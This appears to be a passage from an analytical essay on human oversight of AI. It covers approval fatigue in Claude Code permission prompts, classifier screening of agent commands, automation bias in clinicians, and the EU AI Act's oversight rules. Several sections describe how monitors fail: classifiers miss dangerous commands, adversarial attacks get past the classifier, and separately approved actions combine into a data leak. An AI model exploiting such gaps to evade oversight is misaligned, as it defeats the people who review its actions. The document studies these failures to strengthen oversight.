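The best figures on repeated approval come from Claude Code, which for a long time asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these permission prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue". By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, but only 3% of its permission requests. About half of active command-line users had also written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

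Anthropic then tested how well people check the prompts. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

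Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and the late group may include more people who click quickly. But older research would also predict a fall. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Similarly, someone who has just seen 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect a dangerous one.

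The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or customers of their own to lose, so developers at work may well be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, since the announcement explained why it was making classifier review the default. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, but the announcement doesn't report how often this one would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions.

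Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model labeled 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own settings and the flagged sessions were not a random sample.

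### What the person adds to the classifier

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers refused 143 commands in total, so the classifier also blocked the other 137, which leaves 110 of the 1,053 commands that both allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
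| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or a tester could stop a command, adding the testers would raise the number stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. To stop those six additional commands, every tester would have to answer a whole session's prompts.

The testers caught only 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the missed commands. The two checks together therefore catch fewer commands than their separate catch rates suggest, presumably because some of the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

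This leaves open whether people should review plans or finished work. Someone reading a plan can compare it with what they wanted better than a classifier can, and someone with the finished program can run it. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Writing the ticket developer's midnight bug was none of these, so the classifier would not have blocked it.

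The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them, but it doesn't measure how often they catch bad ones. A user may reject a good plan after changing their mind about the feature, or approve a bad one that reads well.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic treats the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but the experiment is much stronger evidence of this than the rate is. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only that prompt has an approval rate of 99.9%, and one who approves everything has a rate of 100%. A manager could not use those rates to tell which reviewer was reading the prompts.

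People also refuse safe requests, for example because the agent has chosen a clumsy approach. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the share of safe prompts they refuse. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

If *p* is 0.1% and *f* is 3%, a reviewer who catches every dangerous prompt approves 96.9% of all prompts, and one who catches none approves 97.0%. Users who approve 97% of 1,000 prompts refuse 30, and at least 29 of those 30 are not dangerous.

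Planted errors measure scrutiny better because they give a catch rate. With over 1,000 testers, the 13.6% is accurate to within about two percentage points for people working under those conditions. A company's figure would be much rougher. If it planted 20 errors and its staff found 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, which is still enough to show that they are not catching 95%. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, since people need very little attention to notice a command to erase the whole disk.

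### Requests that people cannot judge

Even someone who reads every prompt may not learn what they need to know. Many prompts show the raw text of a command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), technical users can judge that text but other people typically cannot, and a prompt that says only "Allow this action?" leaves everyone essentially guessing.

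*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and people's files, shows why technical knowledge isn't always enough. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the prompt did not explain enough, and some involved both. Unclear prompts can also lead people to let agents act without asking, because a person who can't make sense of the prompts loses little by switching them off.

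*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the missing information is sometimes outside the action being approved. Suppose an agent asks to read a customer list, and its user agrees. An hour later, it asks to upload a folder of charts to a public site, and the user agrees again. If the agent has copied the list into one of the charts, the two approvals together allow a data leak, even though each was reasonable on its own.

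In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Nearly a third checked the file named in the request, which would not help with setup.py. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Focusing on those requests is sensible, but it works only if the danger is visible in the request.

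Reading also takes time. The participants in Yan's experiment who judged every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each, and at that pace 300 prompts would take 40 minutes. Their 60% block rate was far higher than the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, but the two rates are only loosely comparable because Yan described each action in plain English, more than a third of the actions were unrequested, and no one saw as many as 50 prompts.

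People may not notice that their check has weakened. Yan's participants reported similar levels of control under each kind of permission system, although those who set rules in advance let more unrequested actions through. Staff could therefore tell their company that they feel in control while catching very few of these actions.

### Physicians and wrong advice

In medicine, the AI's output is often an argument rather than a command, and a wrong argument can be persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of whether training protects physicians against wrong arguments. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions,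 and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted.

About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so neither the course nor the freedom to ignore the AI fully protected them. But the other group received good advice, which could explain some of the gap. Because the trial had no group without AI, it cannot show how much harm the errors did.

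*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with radiologists in which the effect was large. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
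|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists saw only a suggested category, with no fluent explanation, and most of them followed it when it was wrong, so automation bias doesn't depend on good prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident language worsens the bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that comes close, in which physicians deferred especially strongly to a language model's explanation if they saw it before forming their own view. Asking the AI to explain itself is therefore an unreliable safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and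 that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

Trials with planted errors may exaggerate the problem, since in practice errors are usually rarer and physicians see real patients. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests that physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show that they would have caught a wrong one.

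### Colonoscopy without the AI

People can also lose the ability to check. In colonoscopy, AI software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study of how examinations done without the software changed after doctors began using it routinely. Four centres introduced the software in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

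The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is more certain that the rate fell than by how much. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and thought overreliance on AI might be part of the cause.

The study was observational, and Zhou suspects that differences between the patients explain some of the fall. But the later group had more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, which should have raised the rate. More seriously, the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. If they had become busier and hurried, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but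 not significantly.

Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have changed their habits. Zhou mentions a study in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on, so some doctors may have got used to waiting for it to point something out. Such a habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but would do the same harm when the software failed.

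In a combined analysis of 44 trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. The Polish researchers ask whether part of this difference arose because using AI had already made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. Nobody can tell without knowing whether the doctors in the comparison groups had used AI before.

### The call screeners who overrode the software

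An older case shows people doing much better. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, software gave the staff a risk score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of items in public records. The highest-risk cases were labelled for "mandatory" investigation, which staff could skip only if a supervisor agreed.

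A fault then caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score, though it was often only slightly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been, which let them study how screeners responded to errors that no experiment could ethically introduce.

The screeners noticed many of the underestimates. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% if it was not. The visits that followed supported their judgement. Social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that score range.

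They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 57% of those that should not have had it. But they investigated more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones after the software arrived, so they had not simply ignored it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the work helped, though they could not test them separately. The screeners heard about each case from the caller, and they had time to open the records, which were still correct even when the software had misread them. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and they were free to disagree with it.

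Anthropic's testers were also free to refuse, so that freedom alone isn't enough to make approval a check. Unlike the screeners, they had no separate source of evidence as rich as a phone call and a family's records. The prompts also interrupted another task, whereas deciding was the screeners' whole job, and a screener's mistake could hurt a real child. The screeners investigated about 45% of cases, so neither answer could become a habit, but a tester who always clicked "approve" would have been right almost every time.

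Some of these advantages may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who start work after the score's introduction will do as well as those who started before it. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about later generations of plant operators.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person will supposedly correct it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green proposes that agencies must justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that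 the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

The Allegheny screeners did much of what Green thinks people cannot do, but they worked in unusually good conditions, which a rule requiring only that a human review the score would not create. The study is better read as an example of the evidence Green wants agencies to produce than as a rebuttal of his argument. Allegheny County could obtain that evidence only because its software malfunctioned, so agencies that had to produce it in advance, as Green demands, would often need to run a trial with deliberate errors.

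A weak check is better than none if the organisation would have used the same system with the same safeguards anyway. Anthropic's testers stopped 143 dangerous commands that would otherwise have gone through. But if the promise of human review persuaded the organisation not to isolate the agent, a 13.6% catch rate is a very poor substitute for isolation.

A third response is to write better rules. Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act tells organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Given that requirement, Hallsworth is not entirely fair to complain, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, that the Act demands human oversight without saying whether the overseers will have the skill, attention or motivation for it. But the physicians in the ChatGPT trial had 20 hours of training, and no qualification can guarantee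 that someone will still be paying attention at the fiftieth prompt. A rule could instead require organisations to measure the catch rate, which would answer much of Green's objection.

### Comparing the remedies

Replacing many small approvals with fewer, larger decisions addresses both repetition and time pressure, because a person who approves one plan instead of 100 commands can spend several minutes on it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming progress at points within a task to confirming everything at the end, so the best number of decisions is probably more than one. But developers skim plans too, and a plan doesn't contain the commands, so an agent with an excellent plan can still carry out one of its steps destructively.

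Automated screening of commands is already the default in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in current versions start in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews actions. Screening could also make the decisions left to people more worthwhile. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 89% of dangerous prompts and 2% of safe ones. For every 1,000 prompts, a person who sees only the flagged ones would review about 21, and about one in 23 of those would be dangerous.

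It matters whether the person or the classifier makes the final decision. If the testers could have overruled the classifier and had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have released 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. People would probably look harder at a prompt if they knew that software had flagged it. But in Yan's study, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants in the group it assisted, and they still approved 46% of them. The worst actions should therefore require more than a click. Under Anthropic's system, a user who wants to send secrets to an outside address must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

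Screening also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen it. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Green's warning also applies here, since a company might give an agent more access than it should because a classifier screens its actions. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

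A second AI can also advise the person instead of blocking anything. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which was deliberately wrong in three. One group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other AI models' ratings of the advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method depends on the other models not making the same mistake as ChatGPT, because otherwise the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer.

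Planted errors mainly measure how well the other remedies work, but they may also improve attention by making errors less rare. Airports have long used software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was not there. For agents, the planted command must be impossible to run, as in Anthropic's experiment. For a medical record or a legal brief, somebody has to make sure the error is removed afterwards. Staff should also know that errors are planted, even if they don't know when, or they may reasonably see the practice as a trap.

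Practice without AI is the only one of these remedies that addresses loss of skill. The Decoder reports that experts called for it after the colonoscopy study, along with monitoring of doctors' performance, and Hallsworth suggests paying people to practise the tasks that AI has taken over. The Polish study did not test whether such practice works. Patients examined on practice days would also lose the benefit of the software. Working without AI one day in ten would lower the average detection rate by 0.8 percentage points, based on the figures from the 44 trials. Doctors could avoid that by practising on recorded examinations in which the adenomas are already known, which would also measure their catch rate.

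## Judging a working arrangement against the theories

An organisation can have a check that works and still leave people with too little control. A hospital might employ a radiologist who catches nearly every mistake its AI makes, but give her no way to report that the mistakes are becoming more common. To judge whether an arrangement amounts to meaningful human control, an assessor has to examine it decision by decision.

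### Six questions about each decision

These questions turn the tracking and tracing conditions, and the rule that ability should match authority and responsibility, into a procedure:

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Which decisions matter? | Choices that could hurt someone, cost a lot or be hard to undo, including choices about how to set up the AI |
| Who can affect each one? | Everyone with influence, including people who are absent when the AI runs |
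| What do they know? | Whether the relevant facts reach them, and whether they notice and understand them |
| How much time do they have? | The time between learning of a problem and the harm, allowing for their other work |
| Can they change the outcome? | Permission, skill, and an action that would work in the circumstances |
| Who answers for it? | A named person who knew this beforehand, and records that lead back to their decision |

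The questions about knowledge and changing the outcome draw on *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which breaks both down further. An overseer can miss a problem because she never receives the information, doesn't notice it, or misreads it. Each failure needs a different remedy. For example, training won't help someone whose screen leaves out the important number. Stepping in also takes more than permission. A lawyer may have every right to withdraw a brief, but if the deadline is in 10 minutes and she has nothing to file instead, she probably won't.

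To find out whether the AI's output tracks the right reasons, somebody has to change the inputs and check how the output changes, because questions about people do not establish this. If an AI recommends a brand to invest in, a consultant could double that brand's costs and see whether the recommendation changes. He could then restore the costs and change only the brand's name, which should make no difference.

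Averaging the answers across decisions would be a mistake, because excellent control over the labels on a web page does not make up for having no control over refunds.

### A developer, a consultant and a clinician

For the date filter, the decisions that matter are what customers should see, which code the agent may change, how the dates work and whether to release the result. The ticket developer makes most of these in her plan. The agent decides how the dates work, but she reads that part line by line. She has time to do so because the filter goes live only when she approves it. She can also reject it, fix it or restore the old version. The version history records her approval. The main weakness is that nothing stops the agent from changing files outside her list.

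The consultant hands over the whole task and submits the result, as the self-automators in the Boston Consulting Group study did. He has enough time and full authority to change the memo, but he doesn't know whether the data support its recommendation, so he has no particular reason to change it. He cannot claim a responsibility gap, because he had the interview notes and could have understood them. He is clearly to blame if the memo is bad, although no person judged which brand was best.

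The clinician is a radiologist who reads head CT scans, a case Gaube and colleagues describe in detail. Software marks suspected bleeding, estimates its probability and moves urgent scans up the list. The radiologist can ignore or correct its output, and the hospital's protocol specifies whom to alert about a critical finding. She controls each patient's diagnosis, but the hospital decides which patients the software assesses, how many scans she reads in a shift and when to stop using the software.

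The radiologist also has to decide how much weight to give the software when it disagrees with her. On one view, people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of an AI that is reliably better than they are. Suppose the software is right on 95% of scans and the radiologist on 85%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 18.5% of scans, and the software will be right in 77% of those disagreements, so she would make fewer errors by always deferring to it than by always trusting herself.

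Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects that view because the AI may have missed something the person knows, and because a person who drops her own reasons for an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons at all. Lange would have her treat the output as one reason among others. She should still defer by default to an AI with a well-established advantage, but withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

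- the question lies outside the area in which the AI has been validated
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- she has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider

This is a sensible rule, but the radiologist cannot apply all of it alone. She may know that the patient had brain surgery last week, and can ask a colleague for a second opinion. But she depends on the hospital and the vendor to tell her which kinds of scan the software was tested on and how often it has been wrong. She also has to stay alert for exceptions while deferring most of the time, which people find hard to sustain.

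The three arrangements compare as follows:

| Condition | Developer | Consultant | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Partly meets: her review corrects the dates, but the agent ignored her list of files | Partly meets: the AI responds to the data he pasted in, but he adds and checks nothing | Partly meets: she can supply facts the software lacks, but cannot see its performance slowly getting worse |
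| Tracing | Meets | Partly meets: he could have understood the recommendation but did not | Partly meets: the hospital and vendor hold some of the knowledge she needs |
| Ability matches authority and responsibility | Meets, as long as she has time to review | Fails: he signs off a memo he cannot defend | Meets for the diagnosis if her caseload allows; fails if she must answer for faults in the software |
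| Records lead back to human decisions | Meets | Meets, if he keeps the prompt | Partly meets: several organisations hold the records |
| Control can move during the work | Meets | Partly meets: he could step in but never does | Partly meets: she can set the output aside but cannot change how the software works |

The developer's arrangement comes closest to meaningful human control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that an arrangement doesn't qualify if it completely lacks any one of their properties, which rules out the consultant's. Whether the clinician's arrangement qualifies depends on people she may never meet.

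These verdicts apply only to the cases as described. If the developer skimmed the date arithmetic, she would have the same authority and leave the same records, but her case would be much closer to the consultant's.

### Drivers who felt in control

Asking people whether they feel in control would be much easier. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested how well such feelings match what people do. The 24 participants, students and researchers at Delft University of Technology aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a simulated car along 1.4 kilometres of rural road. The car held its speed at 50 km/h, and the drivers had no pedals. They had to overtake nine slower vehicles without hitting oncoming traffic.

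Each participant drove once without automation and eight times with it. In every automated run, the car's planned path led towards a motorcyclist, and no alarm sounded. The researchers had warned the drivers that the system might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene.

The drivers used two kinds of automation, for four runs each. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steer at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's force through the wheel. In traded control, the automation gives up the steering when the driver applies more than a slight force. It gradually takes over again once the driver's force has stayed below that level for more than a second.

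After each run, drivers answered questions on a scale from 1 to 10, such as how much they felt in control, how responsible they felt and how well they felt the car understood them. George and colleagues based most of the questions on three of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' four properties. They left out the fourth, a defined moral domain, because it was the same for both kinds of automation. They compared the ratings with measures of behaviour, such as reaction time, steering force and how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist.

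Drivers did better with shared control. They reacted faster, needed less peak force, and kept a larger time margin before a collision. They also felt more in control, so in this comparison their feelings matched their behaviour. Some of the difference in reaction time may be due to the method, because the researchers detected reactions differently in each mode.

The match was much worse when George and colleagues looked for links between particular ratings and particular behaviour. They confirmed only one of the 15 links they had predicted, which was that drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. Drivers also felt more in control in runs where they reacted later, a statistically significant link but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

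Complacency could explain this, since a driver who feels in control may pay less attention. George and colleagues doubt it, because shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. But the analysis that found the link adjusted for the kind of automation, so complacency could still explain the link within each kind. George and colleagues also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like control. Or the link could be due to chance. If none of the 15 links existed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one appeared significant.

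Drivers' sense of control differed most clearly from their actual control when they judged whether the car understood them. It could not have understood them, because the automation followed a prerecorded path with fixed settings and never adapted to anyone. Yet the car seemed more understanding when it resisted the driver less. A manufacturer could therefore improve this rating by reducing that resistance, without making the car respond to any more of the driver's reasons.

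Drivers also felt highly responsible in both modes. George and colleagues point out that telling people they were responsible was enough to make them accept responsibility, even though the system's limitations may have reduced their ability to act on it. A company could probably get the same result with a slide in a training course, which would make its staff easier to blame without giving them more control.

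The study was small, nobody could get hurt, and each driver spent only about 14 minutes on the main runs, so it is better evidence about how to measure control than about which steering system to buy. George and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could use such experiments as evidence when applying for vehicle approval. If they do, regulators should give much more weight to what drivers did than to how they felt.

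### Switching for the wrong reasons

Much of what professionals do fits variable autonomy well. They hand over a task on a trial basis, take part of it back after the AI makes a mistake, and give the AI more freedom when it does well.

But people also change how much control they keep for reasons unrelated to the stakes. Some practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey grew less careful out of habit, and the self-automators needed to finish a memo. Convenience and deadlines are good reasons to hand over a dull task, but not to stop checking a dangerous one.

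A useful test is whether the person would have kept more control if the stakes had been higher. Suppose the ticket developer turns off permission prompts before lunch so that the agent won't be waiting when she gets back. If she does this whether the agent is working on page labels or refunds, its autonomy tracks her schedule rather than the stakes. She could avoid this by making the refund code off limits in advance, when she isn't about to leave for lunch.

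Tracing has a different weakness in practice, because people often cannot explain what they approved. The developer who released a feature in a programming language he barely knew probably could not have explained it, although he had read every line. An organisation can check for this by picking one approval in 20 and asking the person who gave it what the change does, what could go wrong and how they would notice.

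The tracing condition requires a person to understand what a system can do and what effects it may have. This is more reasonable than requiring them to explain how all of the code works, since programmers have always used code written by strangers and few could explain all of it. But knowing that the tests passed does not meet the condition unless the person also knows what the tests cover.

### What the theories leave out

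Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues count time as part of a person's ability but do not explain how much time to spend on a check. In the earlier example of delegation, a 15-minute check caught 80% of errors. Suppose another 15 minutes would raise that to 95%. The developer would spend an average of 16.8 more minutes per task, including the extra repairs, and the chance of an undetected error would fall from 4% to 1%. The longer check is worthwhile if an undetected error causes more than 16.8 ÷ 0.03 = 560 minutes of work. Under the theory, the longer check is always better because it gives her more control.

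If the developer counts only her own time in the calculation, she will check too little, because she leaves out the refunds her customers could lose. Under the tracking condition, the relevant reasons include those of the people the system affects, so the calculation should include the customers' losses too. She can then use it to decide when to stop checking.

The theories also offer little guidance on trust that grows with use. An arrangement might pass all six questions in January and fail in June because the person has stopped reading, even with the same software and rules. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that people adapt to technology in unwanted ways, for example by speeding when their car helps with the steering. But their properties describe how to design a system, and include no schedule for checking whether people still use it as the designers expected. George and colleagues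 call for studies that follow drivers for longer. Until there are more of these, organisations should repeat the assessment every few months and remeasure the catch rate each time.

AI that stops itself is harder to judge against the theories. An agent that pauses before deleting a folder responds to a human reason, so it may satisfy the tracking condition better than an agent whose user clicks "yes" to everything. The tracing condition still requires someone to answer for the rule that decides when the agent pauses. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention that a system might move to a fallback state when the person cannot take over, but they do not discuss how far people may relax because the software will stop by itself.

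The six questions can cover this if choosing the stopping rule counts as one of the decisions that matter. Whoever chose the rule should know what it misses. For instance, a company that relies on a classifier like Anthropic's needs some other protection against the commands the classifier misses, such as keeping the agent away from anything the company could not restore.

### What Article 14 asks for

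European law sets some similar requirements. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Providers can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation using it to carry out.

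The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate.

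These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to these systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

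Software that scores job applicants would therefore come under Article 14 from December 2027, and the radiologist's software probably from August 2028. The date filter and the consultant's memo do not look like high-risk uses, so the law would leave those arrangements to the companies.

Article 14 covers fairly well what overseers know and whether they can change the outcome. It does not address how much time they need, though a stop button is of little use to a radiologist who has 40 seconds per scan. It also does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors. It calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the fact that trained physicians followed ChatGPT's wrong advice suggests that awareness is weak protection.

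The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation itself to choose qualified overseers and give them the necessary support, which could reasonably include time. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system.

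### Who can switch the AI off

Gaube and colleagues' paper grew out of a week-long seminar in 2025 and includes a template for recording who oversees an AI system and how. The paper distinguishes three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people deal with single outputs, as the radiologist does. In the systemic layer, they look for patterns over weeks or months and change the software, the training or the way of working. In the compliance layer, they enforce laws and contracts. People in each layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They can also pass problems on to another layer.

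Teams of the paper's co-authors filled in the template for four uses of AI. The completed templates show how differently authority can be divided:

| Use | What the person on the spot can do | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring recorded job interviews | The hiring manager can ignore the score and judge the applicant independently | A technician or compliance officer can stop the scoring |
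| Air traffic control | A controller can override a recommendation or disable a faulty system | Supervisors can merge or split sectors, and developers can retrain the AI |
| Automated insulin delivery | The patient can override a dose, test their blood or switch off the automation | Clinicians can change the treatment settings, and the manufacturer can update the software |
| Reading head scans | The radiologist can ignore or correct the output and alert other doctors | A committee can limit which patients the software assesses, and the clinical lead can suspend it |

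In the hiring example, transcription errors caused by poor sound or by accents the software handles badly can lower an applicant's score. A tool warns the manager about poor transcripts, so she can protect an individual applicant by ignoring the score. But if the software marks down non-native speakers slightly as a group, each of their scores might look plausible to her, while the technician can see the pattern and stop the scoring.

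Air traffic control and insulin delivery show that stopping the AI is not always enough to make people safe. Aircraft cannot pause in flight, so many organisations keep a basic backup system that lets everyone land. Patients have unusually wide authority over their own insulin and can switch off the automation, but they must then manage the doses themselves for as long as it is off. The automation also works while they sleep, so they depend on an alarm loud enough to wake them.

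Filling in the template exposed at least one problem. In the hiring example, two people were formally responsible for oversight, and each might have left a problem for the other to handle. Gaube and colleagues concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. But the exercise tested only whether knowledgeable people could complete the template. The researchers define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, and nobody has yet shown that organisations using the template achieve that.

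The examples are good evidence that much of the control over AI lies with organisations. Suppose the software's miss rate for bleeding in the brain rises from 5% to 10%. A radiologist who sees 20 patients with such bleeding a month would notice about two misses instead of one. That could easily be chance, so even an excellent radiologist could not discover the problem alone. A hospital with 20 radiologists with the same caseload would have about 40 misses a month instead of 20, which should prompt an investigation.

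The organisation also sets the conditions for her work. If a careful reading takes six minutes, she can do 80 in an eight-hour shift without a break. A hospital that schedules 100 leaves her 4.8 minutes for each, and has in effect decided that some patients will not get a careful reading. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A radiologist who followed the oversight policy exactly would look slow under such a target.

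Calvert makes a similar point about weapons. He finds it striking that one framework for controlling them focuses on the operator and leaves out others who can influence the system. He also cites Merel Ekelhof's argument that military control is distributed, so a person can exercise it without a direct link to the weapon. A hospital manager can likewise exercise control without ever looking at a scan.

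Responsibility should follow that control. If the radiologist misses a bleed on the ninety-fifth scan of her shift, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever scheduled her to read 100. If only "the hospital" is named as responsible for a decision, everyone who works there can assume that means somebody else. The hospital should therefore name one person who sets the caseload, one who reviews the software's errors each month and one who can suspend its use. The radiologist should know how to reach all three.
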